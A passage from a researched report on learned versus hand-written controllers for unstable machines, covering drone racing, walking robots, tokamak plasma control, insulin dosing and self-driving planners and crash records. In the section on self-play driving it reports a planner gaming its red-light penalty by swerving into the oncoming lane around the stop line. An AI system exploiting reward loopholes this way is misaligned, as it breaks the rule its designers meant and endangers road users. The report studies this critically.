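| 25 cm | 0.11 seconds | 4.8 times |
| 10 cm | 0.07 seconds | 12 times |

Practicing with a million short sticks wouldn't remove this limit, though faster reactions would. Bode's result is about linear control, but a smooth neural network behaves almost linearly when it makes small corrections near balance, so the limit applies to both learned and hand-designed controllers.

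The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, was about as unstable as a one-foot stick balanced upright. Several design teams used advanced mathematical methods but realized only late in the project that their hardware was barely fast enough to stabilize it. The aircraft flew only because officials relaxed the usual stability requirements.

Stein's point about rescue holds because every motor and control surface has a maximum force or speed. Suppose the pole's deviation grows by 10 percent a step, and the strongest possible push moves it back by one centimetre. At 10 centimetres the push only cancels the growth, and beyond that the pole falls whatever the controller does. A prototype of the Gripen, an unstable Swedish fighter, crashed while landing in 1989. According to press reports that Stein cites, the hardware worked, but the control software became unstable when the control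 surfaces could not move any faster. Compounding error is most dangerous near such limits, because a small mistake can put the system in a state from which even a perfect expert could not recover.

### When simple equations take too much data

A learner could avoid imitation by experimenting with a system, estimating its equations and designing a controller from them. This often works well, but it doesn't always, even when the system is linear, meaning that effects are proportional to their causes. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) proves that for some classes of these systems, the number of samples any estimation method needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the system. This can happen even when the system isn't close to being uncontrollable.

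One hard case is a long chain in which a control acts directly on only one end. As a rough illustration, suppose each link passes on half of the movement it receives. After 20 links, about a millionth of the original push remains. If the measurements are noisy, each extra link roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to detect the movement, so 20 links require about a trillion times as many. Stronger pushes would make the movement easier to detect, but the strength needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and such pushes may be dangerous or impossible.

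Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, extended this kind of result from estimating a system to stabilizing it. (Pappas, a co-author, later chaired the National Academies study.) The difficulty arises in systems with fewer controls than quantities to be controlled. Under further assumptions, they also proved that the difficulty grows at most exponentially with the degree of this mismatch, so a machine with enough well-placed motors can be much easier to learn. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) describes a class of systems whose equations can be easy to estimate because random disturbances affect every part, yet the number of samples needed to stabilize them grows exponentially with their size. A controller designed from estimated equations can fail even when those equations are close to the true ones.

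### What the theory rules out

These are worst-case results. The fourth theorem shows that for any general method that uses only an expert's recordings, without the equations, there is at least one smooth system that the expert can stabilize but the method cannot reliably control without exponential error. The linear results similarly rule out a method that learns to stabilize every controllable linear system from a manageable number of samples.

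The theorems don't prove that a particular robot or aircraft is hard to learn to control. They don't rule out learning when the demonstrations include enough recoveries, when engineers supply the equations, or when the learner can practise. They also don't show that a hand-written controller would be safe, since the person who writes it may get the equations wrong or ignore the limits of the motors.

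The exponential rates may not carry over to driving either. A car travelling at 70 mph and pointing one degree away from the direction of its lane drifts sideways about half a metre every second. If nobody corrects it, it will soon leave the lane, but its distance from the centre grows linearly, not exponentially.

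## What physical control tasks have shown

Learned controllers now handle racing drones, walking robots and fusion plasmas, sometimes better than any controller engineers have written. All three can go wrong within a fraction of a second without correction, so if continuous balancing exposed a general limit of learning, it should appear there. These tests matter because worst-case theorems can't settle how well learning works on real machines. Most of the controllers, though, practised in simulators based on known physics, and few learned from an archive of past operation.

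### Fifteen races out of twenty-five

A racing drone tumbles unless something constantly adjusts the speeds of its four propellers. Human pilots fly it through a course of gates at speeds that can reach 100 km/h or more, wearing a headset that shows video from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to race at the level of world champions using only its onboard sensors and computer.

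Swift estimates its position using camera images, motion sensors, a map of the track and a network that detects gates. A second, small network turns the estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. It was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using equations that engineers had written for lift, drag and the motors. Engineers also wrote the reward, which was based on making progress towards the next gate and keeping that gate in view, since a visible gate makes the position estimate more accurate.

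The simulator didn't match reality closely enough, so the team had the drone fly the real track and recorded where the simulator's predictions were wrong. They added statistical models of those errors to the simulator and trained the network further, which took only a small amount of real data.

Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three champions, who had practised on the track for a week, and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four races by hitting the other drone, which it could not detect, four by hitting a gate, and two because it was slower. Part of its advantage came from faster reactions rather than learning, since Swift reacts in about 40 milliseconds and an expert pilot in about 220. Stein's analysis of balancing sticks shows how much a delay matters in an unstable system.

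Kaufmann and colleagues also tested conventional controllers that plan a path using a physical model. These matched or beat Swift when the physics was simplified and the drone's position was known perfectly, but their performance collapsed when those assumptions failed. Controllers that relied directly on the engineers' physics were too fragile to race, even though that physics was good enough for practice in simulation.

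### When the track changes

The National Academies committee reports that human champions easily beat drones with learned controllers after the racetrack changed slightly, but cites no source. Later experiments support the underlying point. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested several learned controllers in simulation on tracks the controllers had never flown.

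| Controller | Unseen tracks completed |
|---|---|
| Trained on one track | 0.0% |
| Earlier method for unseen tracks | 2.4% |
| New method, given exact positions | 69.8% |
| New method, using camera images | 60.8% |

A drone controller trained on one track had effectively memorized a single path. Adding a gate on the path the drone already flew made it crash. The network received the positions of the next two gates, so it had the information it needed to fly elsewhere, but its training had never required it to use that information properly. A pneumonia classifier that learns to recognize the hospital instead of the disease has the same fault.

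The new method trains a controller on many tracks at once and replaces a track when the controller stops improving on it. It made about 3,000 replacements. A program generates the tracks by drawing a smooth curve and placing gates along it, so a drone can fly every track and the tracks differ in useful ways. When Green and colleagues placed the gates at random instead, a score that combines success and speed fell by half. A simulator can produce either kind of track in any quantity, so the improvement came from the engineers' understanding of what makes a track flyable.

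The resulting controller was about 15 percent slower than controllers trained for a single track, and it completed all four real tracks the team flew it on. That is a large improvement in three years, but the controller still fails on three in ten unseen tracks, whereas human pilots can usually complete a new track on their first attempt.

Claims of generalization also depend heavily on which tracks are tested. *Environment as Policy* (2024), which describes the earlier method in the table, reports a 100 percent success rate on six real tracks that the drone had not trained on. However, *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) reports that each new track is still a separate engineering problem that takes competition teams days to weeks.

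### Two finals in Abu Dhabi

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a contest in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It used one camera and its motion sensors, reached about 100 km/h, and completed two laps of an 11-gate track in 16.56 seconds (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, *MonoRace*, 2026).

MonoRace's result is better evidence about balancing than Swift's, because its network does the balancing itself by sending commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. Swift, like a human pilot, specified how fast the drone should rotate, and a conventional controller set the motors to match. MonoRace's network is also tiny, with three layers of 64 neurons.

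Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the network trained over millions of tries in what Guido de Croon, one of its developers, calls a "pure physics simulator". The team chose the penalties for crashing, missing the centre of a gate and looking away from it. They also randomly varied the simulated drone's properties, many of them by 40 or 50 percent, so that the network would cope with a real drone that didn't match the equations.

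Bahnam and colleagues trained several versions of a drone-racing network, and the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable version completed 88.4 percent of 43 flights, with five failures in about 15 minutes of flying. Most of these failures were related to development or hardware, so the network was only partly responsible. Drone racing is not safety-critical, so the team did not have to make failures rare enough to protect human lives.

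A faster version crashed twice in seven flights. In hard turns the accelerometer reached its upper limit and gave false readings, so the drone lost track of its position. The team programmed the drone to replace those readings with predictions from a physical model of itself, and the next three flights succeeded. Three flights are weak evidence, but the team had found the cause of the crashes and fixed it without more training.

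The simulator predicted the drone's real lap times well but its crash rates poorly, because it didn't accurately reproduce the errors in the drone's position estimates. Poor crash predictions are tolerable in racing but would be a serious weakness for a safety-critical system, because engineers would rely on the simulator mainly to find out how often the system fails.

Humans won the next contest, in January 2026. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that the pilot MinChan Kim beat an autonomous drone from TII Racing, an Abu Dhabi team, in a best-of-nine final. According to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*, each side had won four races when the drone hit a gate and couldn't recover. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, said the difference between them was that Kim could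 crash and carry on. She added that unfamiliar lighting can confuse the drone's camera and that turbulence from another drone can make it lose control.

A single race decided the final, so the result is weak evidence that people are better. But the final showed that, more than two years later, learned drones were still losing races because of two of Swift's weaknesses, poor recovery after a crash and sensitivity to lighting.

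At the semifinal of the AI Grand Prix, a newer contest run by the American defence company Anduril, no team knew in advance exactly where the gates would be. Brejlová's Czech report, *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, describes one drone that flew at full speed into the first gate and broke apart. The Czech team's drone looked for one gate at a time and flew through it cautiously. It came ninth of 15 and qualified for the final.

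### Other drones in the air

MonoRace finished third in the 2025 race between four autonomous drones. It couldn't detect other drones and flew into one while trying to lap it. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones for such races by having them compete in simulation against many different opponents, including earlier versions of themselves.

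In real one-on-one races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, the learned drone completed all five races, while Schaepper completed 53 percent of the race distance on average. When he raced three learned drones at once, they averaged 92 percent and he averaged 58. He usually trailed and took increasing risks to catch up. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the learned drones received their exact positions from a motion-capture system, while he had only his video.

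The drones' performance depended heavily on which opponents they trained against. When four drones trained together, they avoided one another almost perfectly by settling on different routes. But when one of them raced against copies of itself, average completion fell to about 60 percent, because it had learned its partners' habits instead of how to avoid collisions. Drones trained against more varied opponents kept about 90 percent completion in races of four, the number they had trained with, but only 56 percent in races of eight.

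Geles and colleagues conclude that robots will become safe around others through demanding practice with them, not through isolated safety constraints. Their results support the value of practice. Varied practice halved collisions compared with drones that had trained alone, and nobody wrote rules for when to yield or overtake. But the experiment didn't compare practice with a safety filter, so it provides little evidence that practice works better than constraints. People also set the penalty for flying too close to another drone and modeled the downward wind that each drone creates.

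### Learning to walk

Research on walking robots has taken a similar approach. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a simulator that calculated how its body moved from the laws of mechanics. The robot's motors were too complicated to describe accurately by hand, so the team recorded less than four minutes of the joints moving and trained a small network to predict the force each motor would produce.

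That short recording was essential. A controller trained with idealized motors walked well in simulation, but on the real robot its legs shook violently. With the learned motor model, the robot ran faster than it ever had with a hand-designed controller, and it could get up after a fall. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to mud, snow and rubble, none of which were in the simulator. The robot performed better there than it did with conventional controllers based on physical models.

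Humanoid robots are harder to balance, but Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained one in simulation, and it then walked outdoors without further training (*Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*). In 2026, Geles and colleagues cited walking over difficult ground as something learned controllers already do.

One humanoid experiment fits the pattern less well. *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction* (2024), from the same group, trained a network to continue recorded movements, much as a language model continues a text. After training on 27 hours of recordings, the robot could walk around San Francisco. Imitation therefore worked on an unstable machine, but many of the recordings came from simulated robots under controllers that could already balance, including one trained by reinforcement learning. The network thus inherited much of what those controllers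 had learned in a simulator.

### Holding a plasma in shape

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic coils to keep a very hot plasma away from its walls. Some plasma instabilities grow within milliseconds. Conventional control systems reconstruct the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, compare it with the target, and adjust the coils using feedback controllers that engineers must tune for different shapes.

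Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced this arrangement with a single network that commands all the control coils of TCV, a Swiss tokamak. The network learned in a physics simulator from rewards for reaching the intended plasma shape. On the real machine, it produced several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. Google DeepMind, which led the work, reported in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) that the method still had significant drawbacks compared with traditional feedback control, including lower accuracy and slow training. An improved version reduced shape errors by up to 65 percent in simulation and learned new tasks at least three times as fast.

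Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, applied the method to a larger American machine. Their network reads the magnetic sensors and adjusts 18 coils every quarter of a millisecond. In one test, a conventional controller helped hold the plasma's vertical position for the first three seconds. The team then switched it off, and the network held the plasma just as well until the end of the run. This is fairly direct evidence that learned controllers can do continuous balancing.

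The same test also exposed a fault. The plasma's centre stayed in place, but its outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. The heating was stronger than in the training example, so the plasma's pressure was higher, and the network sent 15 percent less current through the coils. The plasma had cooled in every simulated practice run, so the network had little training on pressure that stayed high.

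For the next version, the team kept the plasma's temperature and density constant within each practice run but varied them widely between runs. The new controllers held the shape to within about 1.5 centimetres of the target. They also trained on a different example, so the simulator change may not account for all of the difference, but Subbotin and colleagues consider the simulator's treatment of temperature and pressure essential to the quality of control. More practice in the old simulator would have given the network more experience of plasmas that cool.

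Learned control of plasma shape remains experimental. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping on TCV with another kind of neural controller but leaves routine operation to future work.

### Slower systems and older records

Insulin pumps and cooling plants give a controller much more time. An insulin dose acts over hours and can't be withdrawn, so the main danger is that it lowers blood glucose too far later on. Most automated pumps therefore combine a written model of the body with written limits. Control-IQ, a common commercial system, stops the background supply of insulin when it predicts glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre, and it gives at most one automatic correction dose an hour. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019),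 Control-IQ users' time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 percent, while the comparison group's stayed at 59 percent.

Learned controllers have not clearly improved on this approach. In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, Kovatchev, Castillo and colleagues (2024) trained a network to copy a controller based on a model of the body, and compared the two in 15 people. The network kept glucose in range 86 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the original. The trial met its aim of matching the original with much less computation, but the medical knowledge still came from the model of the body.

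In *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) relied more on records. They used hospital data to build a model of how patients respond to insulin, and trained a dosing system in that model. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre in 16 hospital patients. But the study had no comparison group, and hospital patients often improve under ordinary care.

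The best example of learning from records is data-centre cooling. In 2016, DeepMind trained networks on years of sensor readings from Google's data centres to predict how much energy different settings would use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure an hour ahead, so that the system wouldn't recommend settings outside the operators' limits. DeepMind reported a 40 percent cut in the energy used for cooling. By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly, while the local control system checked each instruction and operators could take over at any time. Savings rose from an initial 12 percent to about 30 percent within months as it gathered more data.

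These are the company's own figures for its own buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reported smaller savings of 9 and 13 percent at two other sites. Still, more data from ordinary operation did improve a working controller in this case. A large building warms up slowly, and its existing controls keep it within bounds if the learned system makes a poor choice. Errors therefore have little chance to compound, and imitation learning theory predicts the best results under that condition.

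### Does a simulator count as data?

Supporters of learning can reply that a simulator is just a very good source of data. The National Academies committee also treats simulation as one way to generate training examples. MonoRace's network learned from millions of tries, and no engineer specified the line it should take through a gate. On this view, the drones succeeded because they were trained on far more data than real flights could have provided.

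A simulator written from physics can't produce information that its equations and settings don't contain, though the reply is right about how the controllers learned to act. For the pole whose deviation grows by 10 percent a step, a controller trained in a simulator learns to push back by 1.1 times the deviation, which brings the pole upright in one step. If the real motor is twice as strong as the simulated one, the same command swings the pole to the other side, 10 percent further out than before, and each further correction increases the deviation again. Even a billion more simulated runs would not fix this, because 1.1 is the right number for the simulated motor.

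Suppose instead that the engineers vary the simulated motor between half and twice its expected strength. The safest choice is now to push back by 0.88 times the deviation, which shrinks the deviation by at least 34 percent a step for any motor strength in that range. But the correction is slower when the motor is as strong as expected, because 22 percent of the deviation remains after one step. This is how random variation protected MonoRace, and it's one reason why the more robust versions were slower. More simulated practice helps the learner find 0.88, but the engineers have to choose the range, and they can't discover from that practice that they chose it badly.

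A few measurements of the real motor would immediately reveal an error in the simulator. Real data revealed such errors for Swift and ANYmal, and very little was enough because the engineers knew which part of the simulator was wrong. A few of Swift's own flights were probably more useful than a thousand champion drone flights would have been, because they showed where its simulator was wrong.

Learned simulators are a stronger argument for large training data, because a model fitted to recordings takes over part of the expert's work by replacing some or all of the equations. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used past experiments on the DIII-D tokamak to train a model that predicts a dangerous instability, and then trained a controller to avoid it. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*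 (2026) cites similar work on HL-3, a Chinese tokamak, in which a magnetic controller was trained in a simulator built from data.

Experimental tokamaks, unlike cars, can survive many failed runs, so their archives contain the events that a controller must learn to avoid. A model trained only on safe operation can badly misjudge what happens near danger, as Yu and colleagues found with a simulated vehicle. Even in fusion, physics can reduce the data needed. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) combined physical equations with a learned model to plan how to shut a plasma down safely. They needed only 311 past runs, five of them in the high-performance conditions that matter most for a reactor.

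Rewards are also becoming simpler. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones were rewarded only for finishing a lap before their opponent, and they learned to fly fast and use racing tactics without detailed expert advice on how to fly. This works because a race has a clear winner and a drone that crashes in simulation can start again. An insulin pump has no equally clear measure of success, so someone still has to decide how many hours of slightly high glucose are acceptable to avoid one dangerous low.

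## Driving as the largest test

Driving requires both image analysis, which machine learning does well, and continuous control, which is hard to learn from recordings. Cars built on each of the three positions also drive on public roads, so the evidence ranges from simulations to hundreds of millions of real miles. Many simulated tests skip image analysis by giving the planner the exact position and speed of everything nearby. They score only how it drives, which allows a fairly direct comparison of hand-written and learned planners.

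### A formula beats the networks

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) made such a comparison in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The test set, Val14, has 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each. In the closed-loop version, the planner drives and the other cars respond to it. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards progress, comfort and avoiding collisions. A planner that causes a crash usually gets zero for the scene.

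One of the planners was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula more than twenty years old:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the target gap. People choose the maximum acceleration, a, and the exponent, δ. Suppose a is 1 metre per second squared, δ is 4, the target speed is 15 metres per second and the target gap is 15 metres. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a 30-metre gap accelerates at about 0.55 metres per second squared. With a 15-metre gap it brakes at about 0.2 metres per second squared, and with a 10-metre gap it brakes at about 1.4.

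| Planner | Type | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 82 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 86 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 64 |
| IDM | Written | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Written | 92 | 42 |

The old formula drove better than every network, although it was the worst at predicting what the human driver had done. Dauner and colleagues' planner, PDM-Closed, uses the formula to generate 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each path for four seconds, scores them with hand-written criteria and picks the best. If even the best path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

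The 2023 nuPlan challenge scored open-loop prediction as well as driving, so the team added a network to PDM-Closed and won against 24 other teams. But the network adjusted only the parts of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's steering controller did not use, so PDM-Closed's rules did all the driving. When the researchers let a network adjust the whole path, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

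The benchmark suited PDM-Closed in some ways. PDM-Closed's scoring criteria closely resembled nuPlan's, and the other cars in the simulation also followed IDM. It couldn't change lanes, which mattered little in these scenes but would be a serious handicap on a real trip. The human drivers' recorded paths scored 94 when the other cars also repeated their recorded movements but only 80 in the simulated traffic, so that traffic clearly didn't behave like real traffic. Still, the learned planners faced the same traffic with the same exact information, and they scored lower than a formula that fits on one line.

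### Networks that practise against themselves

Most learned planners in 2023 were trained by imitation. In self-play, one network drives many cars in a simulated scene, and each car gains points for its own progress and loses them for collisions and other faults. As the network improves, the other cars in the scene also drive better. Gigaflow, a 2025 system trained this way on artificial maps, scored 93.8 on Val14 without learning from any human driving.

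Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) scored slightly higher in *TerraZero* with a small network from the software company Applied Intuition. They also tested it on InterPlan, which turns nuPlan scenes into rarer situations, such as construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) takes the mixed approach. It runs PDM-Closed alongside FlowDrive\*, a learned planner with added selection logic, rejects any path that would cause a collision and picks the best remaining path.

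| Planner | Type | Val14 | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Written | 92.1 | 42 |
| SPDM, 15 candidate paths | Written | 92.3 | 42.0 |
| SPDM, 60 candidate paths | Written | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| Mosaic | Written and learned | 94.2 | 54.1 |
| Gigaflow | Self-play | 93.8 | not reported |
| TerraZero | Self-play | 94.2 | 70.9 |

On ordinary scenes, the best hand-written, learned and mixed planners now score within two points of each other. Their scores differ much more on unusual scenes. Imitation does worst there, as expected, because it depends on what drivers happened to encounter. SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed, gained more than 20 points by considering four times as many paths, so a hand-written planner can also benefit from more computation.

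TerraZero's lead is good evidence that networks can now drive better than rules in simulation, but its training used recorded driving data only for the maps. People wrote the penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and failing to wait at stop signs. They also wrote the programs that filled the streets with traffic cones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, much the same hazards that InterPlan tests. Wu and colleagues credit these generated scenes, not the size of the network, for the result. As with the racing drones, the network did learn, but engineers had decided in advance what it needed to practise.

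Neither benchmark can measure rare failures. By the benchmark's count, Mosaic caused 16 collisions in the 1,118 ordinary scenes. Le Large and colleagues examined them and found that ten were artefacts that no planner could have avoided, such as scenes that began with the car already in a collision or about to have one. At such a low collision rate, fixing the simulator would remove more of the recorded collisions than improving the planner would.

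Self-play planners have more trouble outside nuPlan. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) used HUGSIM, which rebuilds real streets from recordings, to test a planner with the same scores as TerraZero's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the planner scored 0.71 on streets from Waymo's data but only 0.36 on streets from KITTI-360, another dataset, even though it received maps and the positions of other road users in both cases.

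A real car also has to drive from camera images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a self-play planner with exact information, then used DAgger to teach a camera-based network to copy it in a simulator that draws cars as plain boxes. Finally, they adapted the network's vision to real images. In HUGSIM, this network scored 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for a network of the same design trained on human driving. On the hardest scenes, however, the network trained on human driving scored 32.5 and the self-play one 21.6. Human examples are therefore still useful, and the low scores suggest that driving from images remains much harder than driving from exact positions.

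### Rules that practice doesn't teach

Self-play gives a network an incentive to avoid crashes, but no incentive to follow a traffic rule unless breaking the rule lowers its reward. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found this in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* when they trained planners on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them. Their better planner had the equivalent of 57 years of driving practice.

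The researchers penalized the network for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane leading into the junction, so the network sometimes moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the line and avoided the penalty. This accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they examined. Most of the others came from a difference between their definition of a violation and the benchmark's. More training would only have made the network better at using the loophole. The researchers propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

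No hand-written rule covered priority at junctions. In 63 tests, two cars approached a junction or roundabout at the same time, one on the main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59 percent of the tests the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line changed the result in only one test. The network had learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but it hadn't learned which car must wait by law. Either convention prevents crashes if everyone follows it, so training a network only to avoid crashes can't teach it which one a country uses. A human driver who expects the side-road car to wait could hit a car whose network has learned the opposite.

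The missing rule is also hard to write. Sisask and colleagues say they haven't found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded, and they suggest combining self-play with human driving data for such cases. This is a point in favor of large training data, since recordings of local traffic contain many examples of who waits for whom.

### A test of traffic signs

Ordinary driving scores barely reflect this kind of fault. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) wrote automatic checks for the rules behind 34 traffic signs and tested planners on 5,800 scenes in which a sign should change what the car does. In some scenes, the shortest route to the destination goes down a street the car is not allowed to enter. A planner passes only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

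| Planner | Scenes passed |
|---|---|
| Standard planners, written and learned | 2.9–9.0% |
| PlanT-2, a learned planner, before sign training | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2 after sign training | 72.3% |
| The same standard planners with sign rules added | 64.3–80.0% |

The standard planners did badly because nobody had built these rules into them or trained them to use the signs. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, reached its destination more often than any other standard planner but passed only 2.9 percent of the scenes. The researchers then added written rules that constrained its actions near each sign, without retraining it, and it passed 80 percent, the best result in the test.

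PlanT-2 came close to this by learning. After training on successful drives with the signs as an input, it obeyed the sign in 96.6 percent of scenes. In most of its remaining failures, it obeyed the sign but didn't reach its destination. To check that it was using the signs, Smirnova and colleagues hid the signs' identity in a sample of scenes, and the pass rate fell from 72.8 to 15.4 percent.

The training drives, however, came from the planners with written rules. Experts wrote the boundary, software turned it into tens of thousands of examples, and the network learned it from those. A learned boundary can therefore reproduce a written one quite well, but a car that disobeys 3 percent of the signs that matter would be dangerous. The test was also easier than real driving, because the planners were given each sign instead of having to detect it, and most scenes tested only one rule.

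Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, used written checks in a similar way to teach a camera-based network which paths to avoid. For each recorded drive, they looked for paths that stayed on average within a metre of the human driver's but failed a safety evaluation, for example because they ended in a collision. They then trained the network to copy the driver and avoid those paths. It scored about 4 percent higher than the best comparable network on a set of difficult scenes. The safety evaluation isn't part of the finished system, so nothing stops the network from choosing an unsafe path that resembles none of the examples.

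### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars combine learned driving with a separate layer that checks each planned path, and they have the longest driverless record. In September 2026, Waymo reported that over roughly 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The difference was 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers. The reduction in serious crashes was even larger, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

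Waymo compares its cars' crashes per mile with an estimate for human drivers in similar conditions. The result therefore depends on the estimate, which Waymo also produced, as well as on the cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, provided an outside check for an earlier period by studying about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, which makes Waymo's rate 68 percent lower. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower, almost the same reduction as in its own analysis, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

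The researchers first had to make the two sets of crashes comparable. Self-driving companies must report minor bumps that most people would never mention to the police. The IIHS team read the federal reports and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles. Counting all 736 would have made the automated vehicles look several times worse.

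The advantage varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but Waymo had driven too little there for the difference to mean much.

Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, describes several objections to the comparison. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo's cars also kept to slower streets and didn't use highways during the study. Half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was under 25 mph, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes.

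These objections probably reduce Waymo's advantage but don't easily remove it. To match Waymo, an attentive and sober driver on the same streets would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver. A larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how much of its driving was at night. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the same streets.

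Waymo's 271 million miles are much weaker evidence about the rarest failures. American drivers average about one death per 100 million miles, so they would have had about three deaths over that distance, too few to measure a large improvement with any precision. At 25 mph, that distance takes about 11 million hours. Even a perfect record over that time would show only that failures happen less than about once in 3.6 million hours, a limit nearly 300 times higher than one in a billion hours. Waymo also changed its software during those miles, so no single version has driven all of them.

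### Why Tesla has no comparable figure

Tesla, which relies much more heavily on learning, also has to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. But companies don't have to disclose how far their driverless cars travel. ConsumerAffairs points out that the IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because Waymo publishes its mileage. Tesla's crash rate can't be calculated from its filings because they don't include mileage.

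Crash reports are not enough to judge safety without the distance driven. Suppose a company files 20 crash reports and, as in the IIHS study, about 22 percent of them, or roughly four, describe crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported. If its cars had driven one million miles, they would be about as dangerous as human drivers. If they had driven four million, they would be slightly safer than Waymo's.

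Most of Tesla's driving also has a person behind the wheel who must be ready to take over. The driver may have prevented some crashes and failed to prevent the ones that happened. The safety record of these cars therefore reflects the person and the machine together, while Waymo's covers cars with nobody at the wheel. The public figures can't show which company's approach is safer.

### Three broken rules

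A car can break an important rule many times without hitting anyone, and those violations won't appear in crash statistics. American states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is extended to let children on or off. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. Austin's school district reported a series of similar cases, some after Waymo had updated its software to correct the problem. Waymo recalled the software that December.

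The cars seem to have had the rule. According to NHTSA, the Atlanta car stopped at first and then drove around the front of the bus. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the car couldn't see the lights or the stop sign from there. If so, the rule wasn't triggered because the car couldn't see the signals. That explanation may not apply to the Austin cases, and a recall for faulty software doesn't by itself show whether the cars misread the signals or decided too early that they could go. A cautious rule could cover both possibilities by making the car wait for any stopped school bus until it can tell that the signals are off, though some of that waiting would be needless.

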